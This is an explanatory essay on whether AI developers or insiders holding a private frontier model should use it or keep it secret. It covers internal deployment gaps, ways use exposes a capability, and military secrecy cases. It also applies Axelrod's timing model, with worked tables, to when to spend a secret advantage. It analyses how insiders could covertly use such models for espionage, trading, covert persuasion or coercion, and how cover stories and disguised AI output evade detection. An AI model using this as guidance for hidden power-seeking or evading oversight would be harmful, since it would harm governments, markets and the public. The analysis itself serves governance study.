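# The trade-off between using a private AI advantage and keeping it secret

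## What is a private AI advantage, and what can using it reveal?

A private AI advantage is an AI capability that one organisation, or a few people in it, can use and others cannot yet match. The organisation is usually a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) count five such companies in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The holder can turn the advantage into money, political influence or power over a government, but usually only by using it, which tends to leave evidence. Competitors, officials and victims can find that evidence, and their response may end the advantage.

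On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a public report on its abilities and risks, describes a large jump over the company's previous best model. Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced the model, withheld it from general sale and offered it to a limited set of organisations for defensive security work. A company with other aims could have kept the model secret, and a handful of its executives could have used it on financial markets, a government's networks or public opinion months before any comparable model went on sale.

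Those executives would be insiders, meaning people at a frontier developer who have access to models or facts that outsiders lack. Insiders do not all know the same things. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a spring 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders note that companies keep some projects closed to most of their own staff. They still estimate that, in how much they know, technical employees are more than halfway from a well-connected outside researcher to the chief executive.

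Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) similarly defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) instead counts a model as internally deployed if staff use it for work that shapes the developer's own research, training or infrastructure, even when customers can buy the same model. That definition suits safety oversight, where the danger lies in the work the model affects. The first definition is more useful for questions of secrecy, because a capability that any customer can buy is not a private advantage.

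A sale does not always end exclusivity, however, because customers can have the same underlying model but quite different abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block certain requests, including requests on cybersecurity, biology and building frontier AI systems, or pass them to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, with the relevant filters lifted.

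### How far internal models run ahead

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed, without a calculation, that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, likewise said that major models stay inside their companies for months before release. It cited an OpenAI model with gold-medal results in mathematics that the company did not plan to release for months more.

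The dates now available give a more mixed picture. Buck and Anders cover two older cases, GPT-4 and o1. OpenAI's o1 was its first public model trained to reason at length before answering. The dates for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's two documents. OpenAI says it judged on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the release date as 3 September. Astra was already running inside the company by early August, so OpenAI had the model for at least the time between those dates before releasing it.

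| Model | From | To | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, the first main stage of training | Public release | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | Earliest known existence, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | General sale of Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days | Anthropic |
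| GPT-6 Astra | Finding on cyber capability, 7 August 2026 | Start of release, 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | OpenAI |

An average of these intervals would mean little because they start and stop at different events. The 42 days for Mythos Preview fall below Kokotajlo's range, but he counts from when the capability first exists, and some version of the model existed before staff received it. The wholly private period was probably shorter than 42 days, though. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* quotes a company document stating that a small set of outside customers received the model after the staff did, and infers from the partners' published testimonials that this happened well before 7 April. The 105 days to general sale fall within Kokotajlo's range, but buyers of Fable 5 did not get the cyber abilities that had made Mythos Preview remarkable,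 so the gap in access to those abilities remained.

Buck and Anders estimate that an outsider would have to see about two and a half months into the future to know as much as an employee. This is a personal estimate, and it covers information useful for AI safety, not the power to act with a better model. They think the gap has narrowed because competition pushes companies to release quickly; in their view, OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. If one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its AI systems sped up its own research, the pressure to release would ease and the gap could widen again. Each month of lead would then also matter more, because more would happen in it.

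Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants cited scarce computing power, which a company can use to serve customers or for its own research. But ten participants named financial pressure as a reason to release, because developers must show investors revenue. The sample is small and self-selected (182 people received an invitation), and the interviews predate every 2026 case in the table. One participant expected companies to compromise by keeping the strongest model and selling cheaper ones derived from it, partly to guard against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

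### What outsiders can learn

Exposure means outsiders learn at least one of four things: the act (something happened), the actor (who did it), the capability (what the actor must be able to do) and the method (how to do it). They can learn some of these without learning the others, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a developer called Halden has a model that forecasts grain harvests from satellite images three weeks before the official figures come out. Halden buys grain through a small trading firm whenever the model predicts a poor crop.

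- An exchange official notices that someone bought heavily just before a bad harvest report. The official knows of the act but cannot name the buyer, and may suspect a leak at the agriculture ministry rather than a clever model.
- A journalist finds in a company register that Halden owns the trading firm. The journalist has the actor, yet sees nothing unusual in the firm's trades.
- A rumour goes round a conference that some laboratory can call a harvest three weeks early. Listeners learn of the capability, with no name, no technique and no trades attached to it.
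- Notes on how to train such a model turn up on an internet forum, unsigned and without results. Readers have the method and no idea that it works, let alone that anyone has made money with it.

Each discovery makes the others easier. If the official and the journalist share what they know, they can identify Halden as the trader, and an analyst who then studies the trading record may work out what sort of forecast guided the trades. Some discoveries harm Halden much more than others. It loses little if people learn of a single suspicious purchase. If rivals learn that it has the capability, they know that the capability is achievable, and if they learn the method, they no longer have to develop their own.

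Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry about how often one distance can recur among points in a plane. The model remained in limited internal use. Mathematicians could judge from the result what the model was able to do, but nobody could use the proof to reconstruct how it was trained.

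Holders can also misjudge how private their advantage is. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI kept quiet about the training approach behind o1 while wrongly assuming that other companies already knew of it. A company could just as easily make the opposite mistake and believe that only it knows something others have also discovered. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew an important rule about how to divide computing power between model size and training data before Google DeepMind published it.

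### How use gives an advantage away, and to whom

Using an AI capability can reveal it in four ways. The most direct is through captured traces, which are the things its use leaves in other people's hands, such as code on a victim's computer, text on a social platform or orders in a broker's files. Investigators can examine these traces, so they may learn how something was done as well as what was done.

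Results can also reveal a private advantage when they are better than known methods can explain. If Halden's firm correctly predicts nineteen harvests out of twenty and the best public forecasters predict only thirteen correctly, an observer will conclude, even without seeing a model or code, that the firm has something others lack.

The volume or pattern of use can also reveal an advantage, even though each use may look ordinary on its own. Twenty grain purchases, all made at the same interval before a harvest report, would stand out even if any one of them would be unremarkable. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's shift of computing power and staff towards internal work can indicate how quickly it is automating its own research, even if nobody outside has seen the model that does it.

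People can also reveal a company's secrets by talking. Buck and Anders write that researchers at frontier companies occasionally volunteer what seem to be important proprietary secrets, and that friends at one company are a good source of gossip about another. People interviewed by Field and colleagues also mentioned leaks of milestones and a culture of boasting. Kokotajlo expects less information to get out this way, because companies will isolate their most sensitive projects and AI systems will take over work that once required many human colleagues.

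Secrets can also leak without being used. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. An owner considering a particular use should therefore ask how much it would add to the existing risk of a leak.

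The harm a developer suffers from exposure depends on who learns of the advantage. Competitors can imitate the capability, build a defence or speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up. Kokotajlo once held a similar view but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. If he is right, a developer loses less if competitors learn that a capability exists than if they learn how it works.

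Authorities can investigate, demand information, restrict a system or close a project. One participant predicted to Field and colleagues that the FBI would raid a company that kept a research-automating system to itself. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the capabilities of Mythos prompted regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September. A secret can be kept from some authorities even if it leaks elsewhere. Kokotajlo's example is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also expects the leaders of a secret AI project to bring the White House in early, so that the president would treat a later whistleblower as a traitor.

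Targets are the people and organisations the capability works on, such as the owner of vulnerable software, the other trader in a deal, or a voter who reads a message. They can repair the software, withdraw from the deal or become suspicious of the message, and they often need to know only that something happened. Anthropic warned potential targets on purpose by giving organisations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview. Once those organisations repair a flaw, nobody can exploit it, including Anthropic.

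### The argument that use destroys the advantage

One can argue from these points that a private AI advantage is hard to turn into influence without losing the advantage. The argument has four premises, each open to challenge.

1. *Influence over outsiders needs effects on outsiders.* The test is which uses of a secret capability need an audience and which do not. Use confined to the company's own research may have no outward effect for a long time, a prospect that occupies both the regulators of internal deployment and Forethought, a research organisation, in its report on AI-enabled coups.
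2. *Effects leave evidence.* The record of secret cyber tools, of informed traders (those who know something about an asset's value that its price does not yet reflect) and of covert influence campaigns can show how often this held. An owner might get round it through limited use, keeping results within what outsiders expect, in which case it matters how much the owner can still gain. Disguising AI output so that it no longer points to the system behind it is another attempt to defeat the same premise.
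3. *Evidence brings countermeasures or imitation.* It does so only if someone reads it correctly. A cover story, a false but plausible explanation of the result, is meant to make outsiders credit the wrong cause. What victims and rivals did after they found secret cyber tools is a test of how they respond when no such story holds.
4. *Countermeasures and imitation reduce the advantage.* Here the answer turns on time, above all on how long rivals need to catch up once they know what to aim for. If they need years, or if a single use wins a large enough prize, an owner may do well to accept exposure and use the capability anyway.

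## Which uses of a secret capability need an audience?

The owner of a secret AI capability could use it to spy, trade on its predictions, threaten people, attract funding or advance the owner's own research. These uses vary widely in how much outsiders must know for them to succeed. Spying fails once the target finds out, but a threat requires the target to know about the capability, so the two uses can destroy a private advantage in different ways.

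Espionage needs secrecy throughout. A government that discovers an intruder in its network can repair the network or leave false documents for the intruder to find. Armed Forces Journal compares such access to codebreaking, where a country that acts on what it reads may reveal that it has broken the enemy's codes, and must weigh the benefit of acting against that long-term risk.

Private knowledge used for trading needs to stay secret for a shorter time. Halden, the hypothetical grain forecaster, must buy before sellers learn that the harvest is poor. After that it wants the news to come out, because the price will rise only when other buyers learn of the poor harvest too. It still wants to keep its model secret, because it hopes to do the same next year.

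A covert influence operation is a campaign to sway opinion that hides who runs it. It depends on readers being wrong about the source. A thousand letters from invented citizens persuade by suggesting that a thousand people care, so they will not persuade readers who learn that a company's AI wrote them. A good argument may still persuade people even when they know an AI wrote it.

Deterrence, threats, fundraising and the recruitment of allies all need an audience. Investors need to know about a capability before they will fund it, and potential allies want to know that they are joining the stronger side. Apparent strength may matter more than actual strength. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet warships in the Cold War carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked invincible, while American ships with far better technology kept their missiles inside the hull and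 looked unimpressive.

Sabotage and research work with or without an audience. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges in Iran without anyone claiming responsibility, and the machines would still have broken if someone had. A model that speeds up its developer's research does so whether or not outsiders know about it. For both uses, secrecy mainly affects how long the owner can keep using the capability.

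### Why a threat needs disclosure

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. An army that occupies a valley has to be stronger than the defenders, but it does not have to tell them anything. Coercion depends on the victim's decision, so the victim must expect harm, know which behaviour will bring it on and believe that complying will prevent it. Schelling compares coercion to a driver who pushes into an intersection and hopes that the other driver sees him and values his car, a tactic that would fail against a vehicle with nobody in it.

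Schelling adds that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. A company with a hidden cyber capability might secretly disable a ministry's computers. But to get the ministry to sign a contract or drop an investigation, it needs officials to act, and if it relies on fear, it must tell them what to do. Covert persuasion is the main way to avoid making such demands, since it can win officials' cooperation by changing what they believe. Much of what people mean by power over a government depends on such cooperation, so a secret capability is less useful politically than its technical strength suggests.

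Schelling also observes that the power to hurt works best in reserve, unlike force, which succeeds when someone uses it. Nobody carries out a successful threat, so it leaves no code on the victim's computers. The threatener still reveals the capability, but it can hide the method and sometimes, like the writer of an anonymous ransom note, its identity.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador reveals this only after a rogue American general has ordered an attack. The machine guarantees retaliation but has deterred nobody, and General Turgidson dismisses it as a trick when he hears of it. According to *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020),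 the real Soviet Union later made a similar mistake when it fielded a system of this kind, called Perimetr, and did not disclose it for some time.

### When states conceal and when they reveal

The Doomsday Machine would have worked equally well if the Soviets had announced it, but many real capabilities work less well once the enemy knows about them. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) studies "clandestine capabilities", whose military value drops sharply if the enemy takes countermeasures, usually because they rely on a weakness that the enemy could repair. For example, a technique for disabling missiles through their software may stop working after the enemy learns of it, whereas a new tank still works.

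A state with a secret military capability faces a trade-off between political gain and effectiveness in battle. If it says nothing, it keeps the military value but deters nobody. If it claims the capability without proof, its enemy will probably not believe it. A demonstration would convince the enemy but also help it find a countermeasure. Silence is also dangerous, because two states that both hide their best weapons may both overestimate their chances in a war.

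Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states would conceal such capabilities, but Green and Long argue that long peacetime competition is an exception. Long explained why in a 2021 episode of International Security's podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a capability to make the adversary back down, but the adversary can then repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Long thinks disclosure is worth more in peacetime because it can shape what the adversary builds over many years, and the state can lock in the political gain.

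Whether a state should reveal a given capability then depends on two variables:

- *Uniqueness.* A state risks less if it has another way to do the same job, or could duplicate the capability. It will guard its only source of warning more closely than one of several.
- *Adversary responsiveness.* A state risks less if the adversary would need a long time, or a great deal of money, to counter the capability. Software repairs can be quick and cheap, whereas a new class of submarine is neither.

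A replaceable capability that the adversary can counter only slowly is the best candidate for disclosure. A unique capability that the adversary can easily counter should stay secret. If the capability is replaceable but easy to counter, or unique but slow to counter, its holder must judge which consideration matters more.

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States could do this well and told nobody. The tracking gave warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, which few other sources could provide, and American officials expected the Soviets to find a remedy easily. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy then revealed the secret to the Soviets, though not to the public. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range so that their submarines could stay close to home, protected by other forces.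 The United States took years to recover part of what it had lost.

By the 1980s the US Navy had regained much of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and its admirals began to speak about it openly, including in testimony to Congress. They now believed that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew how the Americans were finding them. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long considers the disclosure fairly effective.

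Two shorter cases are at opposite extremes. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, for interfering with Soviet military command systems. It promised a great advantage in war, but the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on, so the Americans did not reveal it. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Green and Long suggest that the risk was acceptable because the ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was hardly unique and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. Even if the Soviets changed their codes afterwards, the disclosure had already shown that they had lied.

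These cases fit the theory, but they all involve the same two rivals, and most theories would agree on the two at the extremes. The submarine case also shows how much the choice to disclose depends on a forecast of the rival's response. American officials in the 1960s thought the Soviets could respond fairly easily. The Soviets did respond, but Long told International Security that doing so was hugely expensive and slow. Officials who had foreseen this might have seen more merit in disclosure. The theory also leaves out an owner's ability to keep a secret. Long said that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to add it, although a spy ring made the most important disclosure in their main case.

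### The risk that others copy the technology

Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, responded to Green and Long on the risk of diffusion, the spread of a technology to others. Neither of the two variables directly measures this risk. An adversary with a countermeasure is protected from a capability, but one with a copy can also use it, perhaps against a third country. News of a breakthrough can also reach states the owner never meant to impress. A capability could therefore look safe to reveal because nobody can counter it, yet be a poor choice to reveal because several states could build one.

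One answer is to treat copying as another adversary response, so that a state asks how quickly rivals could counter or reproduce a capability. Another is that announcements may contribute less to copying than use and theft do. Mahnken's examples give this some support. The Soviets reportedly learned from an American reconnaissance drone that landed on their territory in 1969, and Russia reportedly studied the wreckage of a stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. But the B-1 bomber, which the United States developed openly, also influenced a Soviet bomber. An interview in Airforce Technology links imitation to cumulative use, because accidents happen and enemies stumble on weaknesses. According to the same interview, decision-makers tend to overvalue what they have and underestimate what others might create, which would mean that secrecy often protects less than they suppose.

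### Stealth aircraft and selective disclosure

Green and Long mostly treat an adversary's response as a drawback of disclosure. Mahnken, a former Pentagon planner, points out that a state may want the response. He uses "selective disclosure" to mean revealing a capability to provoke a reaction, such as heavy spending on defences. He proposes asking how much the capability matters to the competitor, how the competitor's bureaucracy will react, how fast it can respond and at what cost, and how soon the owner can take the next step. An owner that already has a successor in development can accept losing the present version.

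His fullest example is the F-117, the first aircraft designed to be very hard for radar to detect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1975 | The American press reports research on aircraft that could escape radar |
| November 1978 | The Air Force launches the F-117 programme |
| August 1980 | The defence secretary announces stealth technology, but not the aircraft |
| October 1983 | The F-117 becomes operational in secret |
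| November 1988 | The Pentagon unveils the F-117, and twelve days later displays the B-2 stealth bomber |
| 1989 and 1991 | The F-117 flies in combat in Panama and then in the Gulf War |
| 1999 | Serbian air defences shoot one down |

For eight years, the United States publicly claimed to have stealth technology while hiding the aircraft. Even at the B-2's public debut, the organisers let reporters see the bomber from only one angle, according to Aviation Week's *1988*. The Air Force Secretary said at the ceremony that the bomber would promote deterrence, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On Stealthy Wings* (1989) reported.

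The United States did not quickly lose its lead after the partial disclosure. Green and Long cite a 1988 assessment in which the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. They also describe an alleged campaign to feed the Soviets misleading technical information, which would have let the Americans reveal what stealth could do while hiding how it worked. It is hard to say how much the deception contributed, because American intelligence had already predicted in 1985 that Soviet air defences' own technical limits would keep them vulnerable for at least ten years.

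Mahnken also reports that the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service. This fits his argument about imposing costs, but the unveiling cannot have caused the increase, which began earlier. Domestic politics and budgets, as well as strategy, influenced the timing of the disclosures. The 1980 announcement helped the Carter administration answer criticism for cancelling the B-1, and came when the programme would soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration delayed the unveiling until after the 1988 election.

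Secrecy had drawbacks too. It added perhaps 10–15% to the price of the B-2, and in 1986 the defence secretary was reluctant to send the F-117 against Libya because doing so would have revealed the aircraft. A secret weapon can also fail because troops haven't practised with it enough. In the 1860s, France developed an early machine gun in such secrecy that its army had little chance to learn to use it, and the gun made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

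A state can even claim a capability it does not have. Mahnken describes American missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984 that were part of a programme to mislead the Soviet Union. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, but the first three attempts missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth, they lit up the target to make it easier to find, and officials announced a success. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because discovery would have damaged the reputation of its real technology. An audience that knows of such episodes has good reason to demand proof.

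### Announcing an AI model while keeping its weights private

A developer can announce a model while keeping its weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it, on its own computers. The public knew about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra while their developers restricted access to them. The nearest military comparison may be the American B-21 bomber. A defence analyst told SpaceNews that everybody knows the country is building it, though the Air Force withholds its specifications.

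One condition for safe disclosure is that the owner can show an effect without revealing the mechanism. AI meets this condition better than most weapons do, as OpenAI showed with its model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. A developer can also prove a cyber capability by reporting a software flaw that it is willing to give up. The software's maker repairs that flaw, but the model may find others. Each flaw is a clandestine capability in Green and Long's sense, while the ability to find flaws is more like the tank, which still works after the enemy learns of it. That ability can still lose value if defenders use similar tools to repair many flaws. Demonstrations that give outsiders broad access to the model are also risky because they may supply the outputs needed for distillation.

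A developer can also lock in this kind of gain, at least when it is money. Investors who fund a developer because of its lead cannot simply take their money back when a rival catches up. Allies may be less dependable, since many joined because the developer was ahead.

How well adversaries can respond depends on the use. Software owners can often fix a flaw quickly once they know about it, so a developer that relies on particular flaws has strong reason to keep them secret. Voters and traders have no comparable fix. They can become more suspicious after an announcement, but suspicion alone does not let them identify which messages or orders came from the model.

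Uniqueness fits AI less well. If a developer's spying, trading and persuasion all run on the same model, a government order to shut down that model ends all three. The developer may think of them as separate capabilities and expect to be able to expose one without losing the others, but they are then a single unique capability, which it should keep secret by Green and Long's reasoning.

The largest difference is that Green and Long write about states, which have no police force above them. The Soviet Union could answer American submarines only with its own submarines, missiles and diplomacy. A government threatened by a company on its territory can search the offices, seize the computers and arrest the executives without needing a technical countermeasure. A company could deter a foreign rival on a government's behalf, but then the government would control much of how the capability was used.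 A few insiders acting without their company's approval would be weaker still, because any disclosure would also alert colleagues who could cut off their access.

A developer therefore takes much less risk by disclosing a capability to investors and commercial partners than by disclosing it to coerce its own government. The table lists what each use requires.

| Use | Requirement | What outsiders must or must not know | Likely effect of wider exposure |
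|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Secrecy | The target must not know of the intrusion | The target closes the access or plants false material |
| Trading on private knowledge | Secrecy until the trade is complete | Other traders must not know the forecast | The price moves before the owner has finished |
| Covert persuasion | Secrecy | The audience must not know who is behind the messages | The messages lose their force |
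| Deterrence | Disclosure | The adversary must believe in the capability and know what would trigger its use | The adversary works on a countermeasure |
| Threats | Disclosure | The target must know the danger, the demand and how to avoid harm | The target repairs the weakness or calls in the authorities |
| Raising capital | Disclosure, at least to investors | Investors must know who has the capability and believe it is real | Rivals learn what is possible |
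| Recruiting allies | Disclosure, at least to the allies | Allies must believe that the owner is ahead | Opponents may organise against the owner |
| Sabotage | Neither | Nothing | The victim repairs the damage and blocks a repeat |
| Faster internal research | Neither | Nothing | Rivals speed up or authorities intervene |

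## When is it worth risking a secret by using it?

A government that has turned an enemy spy into a double agent can send false reports through him. An enemy who acts on an important lie and suffers for it will ask who sent it, so the agent may be able to pass only one such lie. The government should therefore save him for an event important enough to justify the risk, but if it waits too long, the enemy may unmask him anyway. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, saw the same problem with broken codes, new weapons and other resources that may be exposed when they are used.

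Axelrod illustrated the problem with a dice game in which a player has to pay to keep waiting for a good roll. A player who accepts any roll makes $7 on average, and one who holds out for a three or better makes $8.25. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the waiting costs more than the six pays. Axelrod proved that the best policy for problems of this type is to use the resource whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold and otherwise wait. The stakes depend on the resource as well as the event. For example, a trick that hides tanks is worth little in a battle fought mainly in the air.

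### Stealth, persistence and the stakes threshold

In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the idea to tools that exploit flaws in a target's computers. The owner decides once per period, say once a year, whether to use the tool. The model has five quantities:

- *Stakes, s:* what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows today's stakes and how often stakes of each size occur, but not when they will occur.
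- *Threshold, T:* the smallest stakes for which the owner will use the resource.
- *Stealth, S:* the probability that the resource is still usable next period if the owner uses it now.
- *Persistence, P:* the probability that the resource is still usable next period if the owner does not use it now.
- *Discount factor, w:* the value today of one unit of gain next period. If w is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

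Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given period, G(T) the average gain when they do, and V the value of owning the resource. With probability q the owner uses it, gains G(T), and still has it next period with probability S. With probability 1 − q the owner waits and still has it with probability P. So:

V = q·[G(T) + w·S·V] + (1 − q)·w·P·V

Collecting the terms in V on one side gives:

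V = q·G(T) / [(1 − wP) + q·w·(P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per period while the resource lasts. In the denominator, 1 − wP reflects impatience and the risk that the resource expires unused, while q·w·(P − S) reflects the added risk from using it. A lower threshold makes both gains and risks more frequent.

The best threshold also follows from comparing the two choices on a single day. Using the resource is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the owner should use it when:

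s ≥ w·(P − S)·V

Here V is the value under the best policy. Using the secret is worthwhile only if the prize is at least as large as the future value that using it puts at risk.

### A worked example with a die

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. With a threshold of 4, the owner uses the resource half the time and gains 5 on average each time. If persistence is 1.0 and stealth is 0.5, the numerator is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the denominator is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.325, so V is 7.69. The table gives the value of every threshold for this resource and for a less durable one.

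| Threshold T | Chance of use, q | Average gain, G(T) | V if P = 1.0, S = 0.5 | V if P = 0.5, S = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | 6.36 | 4.52 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 7.02 | 4.52 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | 7.50 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | 7.69 | 3.77 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 7.33 | 2.93 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 5.71 | 1.70 |

The durable resource is worth most if its owner waits for a roll of at least 4 before using it. Using it puts 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69 = 3.46 of future value at risk, so a roll of 3 is too low to justify the risk. For the less durable resource, the value at risk is only about 1.02, so the owner does about as well accepting a roll of 1 as waiting for at least a 2.

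Higher stealth has the opposite effect on timing. The next table holds persistence at 0.8.

| Stealth S | Best threshold | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

In the last row, using the resource adds no risk, so the owner should use it for even the smallest gain. Stealth and persistence both make a resource more valuable, but higher persistence favors waiting, while higher stealth favors using it now.

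The best time to use a resource also depends on how the stakes are distributed. A criminal who sells stolen card details earns about the same from each batch, so waiting brings no larger prize and only gives someone time to close the security hole. Under constant stakes, Axelrod and Iliev therefore recommend using a resource as soon and for as long as possible. Their equation gives the same result. If every period offers the same prize c, a resource is worth c/(1 − wS) to an owner who always acts, and the future value put at risk by one use is always less than the c gained from it.

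Now suppose the six faces of the die pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With persistence 1.0 and stealth 0.5, the best policy is to wait for at least 16, so the owner acts on two faces instead of three. Low stealth, high persistence and rare large stakes thus all favour waiting.

Axelrod and Iliev think China ignored this rule in 2010. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler over a collision near disputed islands, China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. It supplied 97% of world exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days. China's dominance was no secret, but it had high persistence because other countries were content to close their own mines and buy cheaply. It had low stealth because the cut-off alerted those countries to the danger, and they began to invest in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited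 for a more important dispute. But they may have underestimated the stealth of this advantage, because other countries still depended on China in 2025, when it restricted exports again and disrupted carmakers abroad.

### How long a lead lasts and how well its owner can hide it

For a private AI model, persistence is the chance that no rival matches it by the next period, assuming no leak or official order ends the advantage sooner. Stealth is the chance that the advantage survives both rivals and its own use. A short lead is therefore a reason to use the model early, and difficulty hiding its use is a reason to wait. The table applies the die example to four invented cases.

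| Length of lead | Ease of hiding use | P | S | Smallest roll worth taking | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Hard | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1 | 3.85 |
| Short | Easy | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 | 4.05 |
| Long | Hard | 0.9 | 0.10 | 4 | 4.55 |
| Long | Easy | 0.9 | 0.80 | 2 | 12.58 |

If the lead is short, the owner should take any prize, even though use will probably expose the model, because the advantage will soon end anyway. Easier concealment adds only 0.20 to the lead's value when the lead is short, but nearly triples it when the lead is long. If every use is conspicuous, a long lead is worth little more than a short one. By this reasoning, a developer has little to gain from elaborate secrecy if it is a few months ahead, but a great deal if it is several years ahead.

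Whether a lead counts as short depends on how often good opportunities come. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* places Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor guessed that openly available models would catch up with Mythos in about six months. Neither figure measures how long a private lead lasts. But if a lead lasts seven months on average and has the same chance of ending each month, its chance of surviving is about 0.86 over a month and only 0.16 over a year. An owner who gets a new opportunity every month can therefore be selective, while one who gets a single opportunity a year should probably take the first.

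Axelrod also argues that in peacetime, if a secret is equally likely to leak in any year but important events are rare, it will lose much of its value before the next event. Its owner then has reason to use it for something less dramatic, such as misleading a rival about which defences to buy.

The best time to use the advantage also depends on the kind of influence its owner wants. Financial markets offer many modest opportunities, so the stakes are nearly constant and a trader with a private forecast should start using it early. Political power more often depends on rare events, such as a disputed election or a war. An owner who wants political power therefore has more reason to wait, but a seven-month lead will usually run out before such an event occurs.

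A short lead can also be a reason to use an advantage early and openly. When Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, it argued that they had to act at once because frontier capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. Such defensive work loses nothing when outsiders learn of it, so the risk of exposure that would make a spy wait is not a reason to delay.

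### How AI lowers the persistence of other secrets

A developer that can find software flaws automatically also affects when everyone else should use the flaws they already hold. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that the growing market for zero-days would bring more people into the search, making it more likely that someone else would find and report any given flaw. Persistence would fall, so owners would use their zero-days sooner and at lower stakes. When they wrote, a flaw could stay secret for a long time. They cite a finding that only 3–5% of the flaws found in two major browsers were independently rediscovered over three years.

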